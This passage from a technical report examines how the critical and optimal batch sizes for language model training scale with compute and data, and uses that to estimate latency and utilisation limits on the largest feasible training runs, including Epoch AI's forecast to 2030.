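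The Chinchilla result overturned this forecast by changing the data requirement. If tokens grow as the 0.5 power of compute and batch size still grows as the 0.24 power, steps grow as the 0.26 power. A run with a million times more compute then takes 36 times as many steps.

A law in terms of total loss has another weakness, which is that the loss can't fall to zero. Even a perfect model could not predict every next word, so part of the loss is irreducible. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla loss formula, rounded here:

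loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ parameters^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ tokens^0.366

For a Chinchilla run of 10²¹ FLOP, this gives a loss of 2.31. The loss can never fall below 1.82, so by Kaplan and colleagues' law the critical batch could grow only about threefold more, however much compute a developer added. An exponent of 0.24 can therefore hold only while the loss is well above that floor.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, avoid this problem by using only the reducible part of the loss. They argue that a better model needs more data to reveal its remaining errors. Similarly, telling a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from a fair one takes about 100 times as many tosses as it does for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. They therefore take the critical batch size to be inversely proportional to the reducible loss, which they assume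 falls with the 1/6 power of compute. The critical batch size then grows with the 1/6 power of compute, an exponent of about 0.17.

Epoch AI's formula supports the second part of the argument. If parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, the formula's two reducible loss terms scale as compute to the powers −0.174 and −0.183, both close to −1/6. The first part, that reducible loss determines the critical batch size, is a conjecture, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph present it as one.

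### Measurements that separate data from model size

Larger runs usually have both larger models and more data, so their larger critical batches could be due to either or both. Zhang and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data separately. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, with batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens each. They kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up and averaged the weights over recent steps, so they could continue each run until it reached the target loss without choosing its length in advance.

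The critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of model size when model and data grew together under the Chinchilla rule, and as the 0.47 power of data when only the data grew, for a model of 302 million parameters. When only the model grew and the data stayed at 3.07 billion tokens, the exponent was 0.087, so a model ten times as large had a critical batch only 22 per cent larger. Data therefore seems to explain nearly all of the growth. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows as the square root of compute, so the critical batch size grows as the 0.47 ÷ 2, or about 0.23, power of compute.

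These results also test the laws based on loss, because a larger model and more data both lower the loss. The next table is an original calculation using losses from Epoch AI's formula and the measured growth from Zhang and colleagues' fits.

| Change | Measured growth of critical batch | Kaplan and colleagues' law | Reducible-loss law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 8 times larger, same data | 1.2× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
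| Data 14 times larger, same model | 3.5× | 2.4× | 1.6× |

Both laws overstate the effect of model size and understate the effect of data. In the first row, the reducible-loss law is close enough to the measured growth that the difference could come from the loss formula, which describes models trained on other text. That explanation is less plausible in the second row, where the measured growth is more than twice what the law implies.

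Zhang and colleagues also give theoretical reasons for the pattern. Beyond a certain width, networks with suitable initial settings behave almost identically during training, so widening them further should not change the critical batch size. For data, they analysed linear regression, a much simpler problem, and found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of examples. The exponent depends on how the variation in the data and the signal to be learned are spread across directions; with one typical setting for the variation, it can be 0, 1/3 or 1/2 depending on the signal. The theory explains why more data can allow larger batches, but the growth rate has to be measured in experiments.

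### How well do the two main measurements agree?

Bergsma and colleagues covered a wider range, training about 400 models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. Their main fit, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, is

critical batch = 0.0471 × tokens^0.462

This again gives a batch exponent of 0.23. The main fit uses only the smaller runs. Including the larger runs raises the exponent in data to between 0.49 and 0.53, or 0.25 to 0.26 in compute. The paper attributes part of the increase to the smallest model, whose critical batch size fell below the trend when trained on very large amounts of data. When critical batch size is plotted against loss, the points fall on separate, roughly parallel lines, one for each model size or each ratio of tokens to parameters.

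Bergsma and colleagues see the similarity of the two exponents, 0.462 and 0.47, as a sign of a fundamental relationship, because the two set-ups differed so much. However, the exponents are based on different definitions of the critical batch. Zhang and colleagues' definition is a fifth of the 2018 critical batch plus a constant, here 307 sequences. The constant is 41 per cent of the total for their smallest model but only 12 per cent for their largest, so it makes the growth look slower. Their fitted parameters allow a conversion to the 2018 definition, which is this report's own calculation.

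| Model | Training tokens | Critical batch, Zhang and colleagues' definition (sequences) | Critical batch, 2018 definition (sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 745 | 2,190 |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 955 | 3,240 |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 1,394 | 5,430 |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 1,889 | 7,910 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 2,533 | 11,130 |

While the data grew 14-fold, the critical batch grew 3.4-fold by one definition and 5.1-fold by the other. A power law through the five points has an exponent of 0.47 in the third column and 0.62 in the fourth, so the batch exponent under the 2018 definition is 0.31. The fit uses only five points, and Zhang and colleagues' own refits suggest the opposite trend, with the exponent in data falling from 0.48 for an overhead of 10 per cent to 0.44 for 50 per cent. The direct measurements are still consistent with a batch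 exponent from about 0.23 to 0.31.

The two studies' estimates of the critical batch size are closer than Bergsma and colleagues thought. Zhang and colleagues write their data law as 22.91 × D^0.47. The caption gives D in billions of tokens, but their own forecasts fit only if D is in millions and the result is in 512-token sequences. When both D and the batch size are measured in tokens, the coefficient is therefore about 17.7, whereas Bergsma and colleagues used 22.91. With the corrected coefficient and the fivefold conversion between the two definitions of critical batch size, Zhang and colleagues' law gives 10 million tokens for a Chinchilla run of 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 9 million from Bergsma and colleagues' law.

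Bergsma and colleagues' law also fits an older result. It gives a critical batch of about 12 million tokens for BERT, a 2018 language model trained on 85 billion tokens. LAMB's developers, who designed it as an optimiser for large batches, had found that doubling the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens did not make BERT train faster.

### Laws for the optimal batch size

*DeepSeek LLM* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on its first language models, contains the highest widely used exponent. Its fit for the optimal batch size, in tokens, is 0.292 × compute^0.3271. A forecaster who uses 0.33 as the exponent for the critical batch size is assuming that it grows at the same rate as the optimal batch size, which may not be true.

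The fit also relates batch size to compute alone, although DeepSeek's researchers noticed that the best settings varied slightly with how a run divided its compute between model and data. If data determines the useful batch size, an overtrained model (one with more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends) can use a larger batch than a Chinchilla model with the same compute. Fitting runs that become more overtrained as compute grows would then produce too high an exponent.

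Other studies have fitted the optimal batch size empirically. Schaipp compares four laws in which it grows as a power of the amount of training data. The exponent is 0.383 for Bergsma and colleagues, 0.571 for the 2025 Step Law, 0.566 for Schaipp's own fit to the same training runs, and 0.688 for DeepSeek's law, after conversion to this form. As powers of compute, the exponents are 0.19, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.33, in the same order.

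Schaipp's fit has separate terms for batch size and steps:

loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ batch^β + C ÷ steps^γ

For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch shrinks the third term but leaves fewer steps, which increases the fourth. The optimal batch grows as the γ/(β + γ) power of the data, whatever the model size. The same formula implies that the critical batch grows with the same exponent, 0.566. The critical batch is the number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps for a given loss. That minimum is the number of steps needed when the third term vanishes, and it grows as the β/(β + γ) power of the data. This derivation is original. It suggests a batch exponent of 0.28 for the critical batch as well, although the formula assumes that model size has no effect.

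Schaipp also shows that such exponents can be sensitive to the data used. Fitting a power law directly to the best batch sizes gave an exponent of 0.584 with all the data, but 0.468 without the largest token budget for each model size. The three-term formula gave more stable exponents, from 0.555 to 0.580, even when Schaipp kept only two or three batch sizes per setting. However, its estimate of the irreducible loss on these runs was about zero, which cannot be right for language.

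### Batch sizes that change during a run

The laws so far use one batch size to describe a whole run. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size within a run and found that it levelled off near 17 million tokens for both of their models. The similarity between the models supports the view that model size matters little, but the plateau is harder to reconcile with steady growth. If the critical batch size for a whole run keeps growing as the 0.47 power of data, the critical batch size within a run must keep rising too, by a factor of 2.3 between 100 billion and 600 billion tokens. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the power law. If the plateau were permanent, the batch exponent would eventually fall to zero.

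Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, question the 2018 trade-off formula. They studied a common schedule in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. While the rate was constant, loss curves for different batch sizes crossed. Small batches needed less data to reach a high loss but more to reach a low one. This contradicts the 2018 formula, which implies that a smaller batch never needs more data. Zhou and colleagues replace the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which a run can't reach a given loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches it with the least data. Both grew as the loss fell.

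Zhou and colleagues trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, all at the same learning rate. Small batches usually need a lower learning rate, so the crossing may partly reflect poor tuning, a problem Shallue and colleagues warned about in 2018. The finding also has limited relevance to forecasts. For large batches, Zhou and colleagues' formula has the same shape as the 2018 formula it replaces, with data needs rising steeply as the number of steps approaches a minimum. The two formulas differ for small batches, which a developer in a hurry would not use.

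Increasing the batch size during a run seems to help somewhat. Zhou and colleagues raised it from 2 to 4, 5 and then 6 million tokens at intervals of 125 billion tokens, and got a lower training loss than with a constant 4 million. If each stage lasted 125 billion tokens, however, the growing batch took more steps, about 140,000 compared with 125,000 for the constant one.

*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives the best batch size schedule for a given number of steps and tokens, which depends on how the learning rate changes. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a constant batch size is best. If it stays constant for 90 per cent of the run and then falls, the batch size should start at about half its average and end at 2.3 times the average. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, such schedules improved compute efficiency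 by 6 to 15 per cent. That gain is useful in an expensive run, but a forecast over many orders of magnitude depends far more on the exponent.

### Extrapolating to 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP

Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP uses about 183 trillion tokens and one of 10³⁰ FLOP about 1,830 trillion. The table shows an original calculation that applies each law to these two runs. For the two laws based on loss, the calculation uses only each law's exponent and starts from Bergsma and colleagues' value of 9 million tokens at 10²¹ FLOP. All critical batch sizes follow the 2018 definition.

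| Law | Batch exponent | Batch at 10²¹ FLOP (million tokens) | At 10²⁸ FLOP | At 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical batch** | | | | |
| Reducible loss (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph) | 0.17 | 9 | 130 | 290 |
| Data (Bergsma and colleagues) | 0.23 | 9 | 370 | 1,100 |
| Data (Zhang and colleagues, times five) | 0.23 | 10 | 450 | 1,300 |
| Total loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.24 | 9 | 430 | 1,300 |
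| Data (Zhang and colleagues, recalculated above) | 0.31 | 10 | 1,500 | 6,200 |
| **Optimal batch** | | | | |
| Data (Bergsma and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.8 | 18 | 44 |
| Data (Schaipp) | 0.28 | 0.8 | 79 | 290 |
| Compute (DeepSeek) | 0.33 | 2.2 | 420 | 1,900 |

At 10²¹ FLOP, the laws predict nearly the same critical batch, partly because two of them start from the same value. At 10²⁸ their predictions differ by a factor of 11, and at 10³⁰ by a factor of 21. The row for Kaplan and colleagues uses their exponent without adjustment. With an irreducible loss of 1.82, their law would keep the critical batch below 30 million tokens in both columns. A permanent plateau like the one Merrill and colleagues measured would keep it at 17 million.

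The extrapolations go far beyond the data. Bergsma and colleagues' largest run with a full set of batch sizes had 1.7 billion parameters and 137 billion tokens, or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Runs of 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP are 6.9 and 8.9 orders of magnitude larger. Zhang and colleagues' largest run used 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the gaps are 7.7 and 9.7 orders. In tokens, the gaps are about half as wide, at 3.1 and 4.1 orders for Bergsma and colleagues and 3.9 and 4.9 for Zhang and colleagues. The token figures matter more if data determines the limit. Even so, an error of 0.05 in the batch exponent changes the result at 10²⁸ FLOP by a factor of 2.2.

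### Batch sizes in large runs

Developers of some large models have published their batch sizes, and these runs are much closer in scale to the forecast runs. Li and colleagues collected the figures in the next table, except those for DeepSeek-V3, which come from DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024. The fourth column gives the result of applying Bergsma and colleagues' law to the number of training tokens.

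| Model | Training tokens | Batch (million tokens) | Critical batch by the law (million tokens) | Largest batch ÷ critical batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 0.03, rising to 3.2 | 19 | 0.16 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 1.5, then 3 | 39 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 4, then 8, then 16 | 120 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 12.6, rising to 62.9 | 117 | 0.54 |
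| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 67 | 120 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (2026) | – | rising to 75.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro (2026) | – | rising to 94.4 | – | – |

All the batches from training runs with a known token count are below the critical size that the law gives. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's would be too if the model trained on more than about 9 trillion tokens. These figures are consistent with the law but can't confirm it, because developers have no particular reason to train at the critical batch size. A smaller batch can save compute but takes longer, so a developer in a hurry may go above the critical size. Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 trained on almost the same number of tokens, but Kimi K2's batch was four times as large. Kimi K2 also used a different kind of optimiser, which may tolerate larger batches.

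Some researchers deliberately stay below the critical batch size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses Zhang and colleagues' critical batch size, reduced by 20 per cent and then rounded down to a power of two, which leaves between 40 and 80 per cent of the computed value. Zhang and colleagues' definition is already much stricter than the 2018 one, so these batches were probably less than a fifth of the 2018 critical size. The choice of batch size also depends on the number of chips, their memory and how engineers split up the model.

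Published batch sizes are more useful as evidence against very low limits. If the critical batch size stayed at 17 million tokens, DeepSeek-V3's batch would have been 3.7 times that size for most of the run, and by the trade-off formula the run would have needed 4.7 times the minimum data. DeepSeek is unlikely to have accepted so much waste, so probably either the plateau that Merrill and colleagues found doesn't apply to all models or their test measures something different from the 2018 critical batch size.

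### Would better algorithms raise the limit?

The effect of algorithmic progress on the batch-size limit also depends on whether loss or data sets that limit. Suppose a new architecture halves the reducible loss with the same parameters, tokens and compute. Under the reducible-loss law, the critical batch doubles, so a run at the critical batch takes half as many steps. Under a data-based law, the critical batch stays the same because the model still trains on the same number of tokens.

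Algorithmic progress can change which law forecasts faster growth in the critical batch size. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible-loss law alone makes the critical batch grow by a factor of 1.31 a year, and Bergsma and colleagues' law by 1.45. Suppose algorithms also improve threefold a year, Epoch AI's central estimate, and that this lowers the loss as much as three times more compute would. The reducible-loss law then gives 15^(1/6), or 1.57 a year, while Bergsma and colleagues' law still gives 1.45 because it depends on the amount of training data. A forecast that uses the exponent of 1/6 but ignores algorithmic progress therefore leaves out part of the growth that the reducible-loss law implies.

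Better algorithms can still shorten training if the amount of data determines the batch-size limit. Under Bergsma and colleagues' law, an algorithm that reaches the same loss with half the tokens would reduce the critical batch size by 27 per cent, but the number of steps would still fall by 31 per cent. This would help a developer reach a given capability sooner, but not spend a given amount of compute within a fixed time, which is what compute forecasts are about.

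The experiments that varied model size and data separately suggest that the amount of data, rather than model size, limits the critical batch size. But Zhang and colleagues and Bergsma and colleagues each kept their training method largely the same, so they did not test whether a better algorithm changes the critical batch size for a given amount of data.

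## How do compute growth and batch limits combine into a largest feasible run?

The compute growth rate and the batch exponent together determine how much faster a cluster must complete training steps each year. If compute grows fivefold a year and runs stop getting longer, training tokens grow 2.24-fold a year under the Chinchilla rule. With the batch exponent of 1/6 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, the critical batch grows 1.31-fold, so the number of steps grows 1.71-fold (2.24 ÷ 1.31). Since the runs take no longer, steps per second must also grow 1.71-fold.

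Larger models also require more sequential work in each step, because they have more layers and each layer needs the output of the one before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that in the models DeepMind trained for the Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew as about the 0.27 power of the number of parameters. If parameters grow 2.24-fold a year, layers grow 1.24-fold, so the number of layers processed per second must grow about 2.1-fold a year (1.71 × 1.24). The table repeats this original calculation for two higher batch exponents.

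| Batch exponent | Batch size, growth per year | Steps per second | Layers per second | Layers per second over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.31× | 1.71× | 2.1× | 43× |
| 0.23 | 1.45× | 1.54× | 1.9× | 26× |
| 0.33 | 1.70× | 1.31× | 1.6× | 12× |

Developers can shorten each training step by dividing it among more chips, but communication between the chips sets a minimum step time. The largest feasible run therefore depends on that minimum.

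### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the largest run that could finish in three months if every operation took its minimum time. They treat each layer of the model as two consecutive matrix multiplications. A training step passes through the layers twice, forwards to make the predictions and backwards to compute the gradient, so each layer needs four multiplications in sequence. The backward pass has twice as many multiplications as the forward pass, but half of them compute the gradients for the weights. No other layer depends on those results, so other chips can do these multiplications at the same time.

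They assume each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of this is overhead inside the chip. On an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, they found that even a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds with Nvidia's standard software. The rest allows for messages between chips, which also take microseconds. The following calculation uses a batch of 4 million tokens and a model of 100 layers.

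- Minimum step time: 4 × 100 layers × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
- Steps in three months, or 7.9 million seconds: 7.9 million ÷ 0.0036 = 2.2 billion.
- Tokens: 2.2 billion × 4 million = 8.8 × 10¹⁵.
- Parameters, at 20 tokens each: 8.8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 440 trillion.
- Compute: 120 × (440 trillion)² = 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

As a single formula, this is

limit = 120 × [batch size × run time ÷ (80 × layers × latency)]²

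The number of chips does not appear in the formula, so buying more of them doesn't raise the limit. All four quantities are squared, so doubling the batch size quadruples the compute limit, and doubling the latency cuts it to a quarter. For this reason, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe the result as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses 120 layers instead of 100 in the same derivation and gets 400 trillion parameters, but the compute limit still rounds to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

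Current runs are far from this limit. In the earlier example based on Llama 3.1 405B, a step took six seconds. The depth rule gives a model of that size about 120 layers, so its minimum step time would be 4.3 milliseconds, about 1,400 times shorter. Cost would also be prohibitive long before a run reached the limit. At the H100 speed used in that example, 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months would require about 7 billion chips, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

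### The utilisation cliff

Well before the latency wall, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but moves only 3n² numbers, so large matrices keep the chip busy and small ones leave it waiting. The arithmetic and the data movement take equal time when the matrices have about 900 rows.

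Larger runs bring chips closer to this point because they divide the work more finely. If run length and utilisation stay the same, ten times the compute requires ten times the chips. But the work that chips can do in parallel within one layer depends on layer size and batch size, and it grows only 3.4-fold under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's scaling rules, so each chip gets a smaller piece. The chips also have to exchange these pieces over networks that are slower than their own memory.

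The utilisation cliff is the run size at which these delays start to cut utilisation substantially. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate it with a formula much like the one for the latency wall, but use the smallest efficient piece of work instead of the smallest possible one. For a server with eight H100s, that piece is a block of weights with 26,400 rows and columns, applied to 591 tokens. Sending results to other servers would take longer than the arithmetic if the block were smaller, as would reading and writing the gradients if there were fewer tokens. A server running at full speed takes about 104 microseconds to process this piece.

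An efficient schedule also makes each step longer. To keep every chip busy, engineers can put each layer on its own group of chips and send the batch through in small portions, at least twice as many as there are layers. Each group does six multiplications per portion, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With the minimum number of portions, a step therefore takes as long as 12 multiplications per layer instead of four. The table gives both limits, recalculated in the same way.

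| | Latency wall | Utilisation cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Time per multiplication | 9 microseconds | 104 microseconds |
| Multiplications in sequence, per layer | 4 | 12 |
| Step time with 100 layers | 3.6 milliseconds | 125 milliseconds |
| Steps in three months | 2.2 billion | 63 million |
| Tokens | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Parameters | 440 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

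The cliff is about 40 times the estimated size of Grok 4. A run that large would need about 6 million H100s at the speed used earlier.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulator that includes many details the formula leaves out. For a given amount of compute, it works in this order:

1. It sets the model's size, depth, training data and batch size from scaling rules. The batch starts at about 4 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grows as the 1/6 power of compute, which makes it 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
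2. For a cluster of a given size, it tries every way of combining data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, within and between servers.
3. It calculates the step time for each combination from the speed of the arithmetic, of each level of the chip's memory and of each level of the network. Transfers that can happen during the arithmetic add time only if they take longer than it does. Latencies are added on top.
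4. It repeats the search with different numbers of chips until it finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months.

Utilisation is the arithmetic in the run divided by what that cluster could have done in three months. The cliff is the run size at which utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s and a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the cliff is again 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

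Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* estimates the largest three-month training run that would have been efficient on the graphics chips used for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP on 16 million chips, with 1,024 copies of the model, each divided into 32 groups of layers and each group spread over 512 chips. Several of the inputs, including the latencies, were guesses.

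The formula agrees with the simulator, which shows that it captures the main effects, but this isn't independent evidence for the cliff because both use similar scaling rules. Testing the cliff on real hardware would take millions of chips. The simulator also assumes that chips never fail, which makes its results somewhat optimistic.

Beyond the cliff, a developer can still train faster by paying for more chips, whereas at the latency wall extra chips add no speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation beyond the cliff to fall roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling a cluster's speed would take 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips instead of twice as many.

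### When batch size and depth grow with the run

The derivation of the wall applies a batch size of 4 million tokens and a depth of 100 layers to a run about 70 million times larger than one where those numbers are realistic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph justify this on the grounds that only the ratio of batch size to depth matters, and that the two should grow at similar rates. They also give a general formula for when the rates differ.

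The formula starts from a reference run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the size of GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of this size trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. With 4 million tokens per batch, it takes 250,000 steps. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, the run could in theory finish in 15 minutes. Three months is about 8,800 times as long, and larger runs gradually use up this margin.

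The margin shrinks at a rate that follows from the scaling rules. The number of steps grows as compute to the power of 0.5 minus the batch exponent. Depth grows as the 0.27 power of parameters, which is the 0.135 power of compute. If α is the batch exponent minus this depth exponent, the minimum run time is

minimum run time = 15 minutes × (compute ÷ T₀)^(0.5 − α)

where T₀ is the 3 × 10²³ FLOP of the reference run. The wall is where the minimum run time reaches three months:

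limit = T₀ × 8,800^(1/(0.5 − α)) = T₀ × (flat limit ÷ T₀)^(1/(1 − 2α))

The flat limit is the 2 × 10³¹ FLOP derived above, where α is zero and batch size and depth grow at the same rate. The two forms are equal because the flat limit is 8,800² times T₀. The same formula works for the utilisation cliff, with a flat limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The next table is an original calculation, except for the last column, which gives results from the simulator. The middle value in that column comes from Epoch AI, and the others come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

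| Batch exponent | α | Latency wall (FLOP) | Cliff by the formula (FLOP) | Cliff in the simulator (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.135 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁷ | – |
| 0.135 | 0 | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁸ | – |
| 1/6 | 0.03 | 8 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.235 | 0.1 | 2 × 10³³ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.335 | 0.2 | 4 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³³ |

The wall is very sensitive to the batch exponent, α. Raising α by 0.05 raises the wall about tenfold if α starts at 0.03, and nearly 80-fold if it starts at 0.15. The wall in the bottom row of the table is too high to matter in practice. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at up to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP for an α of about 0.2, and note that such a run would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

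The wall disappears as α approaches 0.5, where the batch grows so much faster than the depth that the minimum run time no longer depends on the size of the run. Given enough chips, a run a million times larger than the reference run could still finish in 15 minutes. With depth growing as it does now, reaching an α of 0.5 would take a batch exponent of 0.635, so the batch would have to grow faster than the training data. If depth stopped growing, a batch exponent of 0.5 would be enough. None of the measured laws reaches either exponent, but even at an α of 0.4 the formula allows a run of up to 10⁶³ FLOP, so chips, power or data would stop the run first.

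The starting batch size matters as well as the exponent, and explains much of the difference between the formula and the simulator in the last two rows, where the simulations replaced the usual batch rule with published laws. For the reference run, Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch of about 8 million tokens, and DeepSeek's law gives an optimal batch of 14 million. Using these instead of 4 million raises the cliff predicted by the formula to about 2 × 10³⁰ and 10³³ FLOP, respectively, close to the simulator's results.

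The starting value of 4 million tokens is roughly the batch size OpenAI used for GPT-3, not a measured limit. Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a critical batch of about 34 million tokens for the reference run. With that starting value and their batch exponent of 0.23, the wall is near 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP and the cliff near 5 × 10³¹, before counting the extra data that training at the critical batch size requires. If the critical batch instead stayed at 17 million tokens, the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured, the wall would be at only 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The evidence on batch sizes therefore leaves the wall's position uncertain by almost five orders of magnitude, even with the same chips, depth rule and run length.

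### Changing the amount of data per parameter

A developer could also raise the limit by training on fewer tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. With batch size and depth fixed, the largest possible run is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per parameter, so training on 10 instead of 20 would double it to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI does not consider this a plausible solution, because an undertrained model is less capable for the same compute.

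Developers are more likely to overtrain, which lowers the limit on the largest feasible run. With 100 times the Chinchilla amount of data per parameter, the limit falls to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the critical batch stays fixed. The reduction is much smaller if the critical batch grows with the data, as most measurements suggest. Using Bergsma and colleagues' law for that growth, and the depth rule to account for the smaller model's fewer layers, the same increase in data per parameter lowers the limit only about fivefold (again an original calculation).

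Bergsma and colleagues find that overtraining, or training a small model on more data, can offer the best compromise between speed and compute, because each step is faster and the larger dataset makes larger batches useful. This is consistent with the calculation above because they compare ways to reach a given loss, while the wall limits how much compute a run can use.

### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

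In 2024, Epoch AI included the latency wall in a broader forecast of how far training could scale by 2030. It asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, which would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then. For each of four constraints, it estimated the largest feasible run as an 80 per cent interval, assuming that runs last two to nine months.

| Constraint | Main quantities in the estimate | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
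|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A run has to satisfy all the constraints, so the tightest one limits its size. Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest, followed by chips, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. Even the low end of the latency range is 15 times that. With Epoch AI's assumptions of 60 million tokens per batch and 400 microseconds per layer, a Chinchilla run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have about 400 layers and 14 million steps. Its minimum length would be about 26 days, well within the nine months allowed.

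The forecast did not include the utilisation cliff, although Epoch AI said it expected slow data movement to be a tighter constraint than latency on current hardware. Including the cliff would not change the forecast's conclusion under its own assumptions. With the forecast's batch size, run length and depth rule, the formula for the cliff gives about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is above the forecast's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Utilisation starts to fall at a tenth of the forecast's figure in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, but those use smaller batches and runs of only three months.

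### Why the two latency estimates agree

Epoch AI's range for the latency wall, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2 × 10³¹, although the two estimates use very different inputs. Epoch AI first calculated the wall for communication within servers. It counted eight multiplications per layer and step, at 13.7 microseconds each, and rounded the result up to 120 microseconds per layer. Then it allowed for communication between servers, which takes longer as more servers take part. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, that came to about 400 microseconds per layer.

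| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI, within servers | Epoch AI, between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (tokens) | 4 million | 60 million | 60 million |
| Run length | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Layers | 100 | about 900 | about 700 |
| Minimum time per layer | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds | 400 microseconds |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 2 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³¹ | 7 × 10³⁰ |

The forecast's layer counts are calculated here from its depth rule. Its batch is 15 times larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's and its run is three times longer, which together would raise the wall by a factor of 45², or about 2,000. In the middle column, nine times as many layers and 3.3 times the latency per layer lower it by a factor of about 900, so the wall ends up only two or three times higher than theirs. With the latency between servers, it ends up lower than theirs.

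The agreement is therefore partly a coincidence. If the forecast had kept its depth rule and its 120 microseconds per layer but used Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's batch size of 4 million tokens and training time of three months, the latency wall would have been at about 10²⁹ FLOP. Latency would then have ruled out the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the forecast gave as feasible.

Of the two batch sizes, 60 million tokens looks more realistic for very large runs. When Epoch AI chose it, it was only a rumoured figure for GPT-4, but DeepSeek-V3 has since been trained with batches of 63 million tokens. The forecast's nine-month run is a generous assumption, since it is about the longest Epoch AI considers worthwhile. Epoch AI also makes a stricter assumption about latency than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, which it justifies partly by assuming today's network layouts. Direct connections between all servers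 would avoid some of the delay.

The figures in the table assume that the batch stays at 60 million tokens regardless of the size of the run. Under this assumption, the forecast's full range for the latency wall is 2 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The published range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP is instead based on a batch that grows as the cube root of model size, equivalent to a batch exponent of 1/6. That range reflects uncertainty about inputs such as run length and latency, but not about whether the batch exponent is 1/6 or 0.23, which could matter more.

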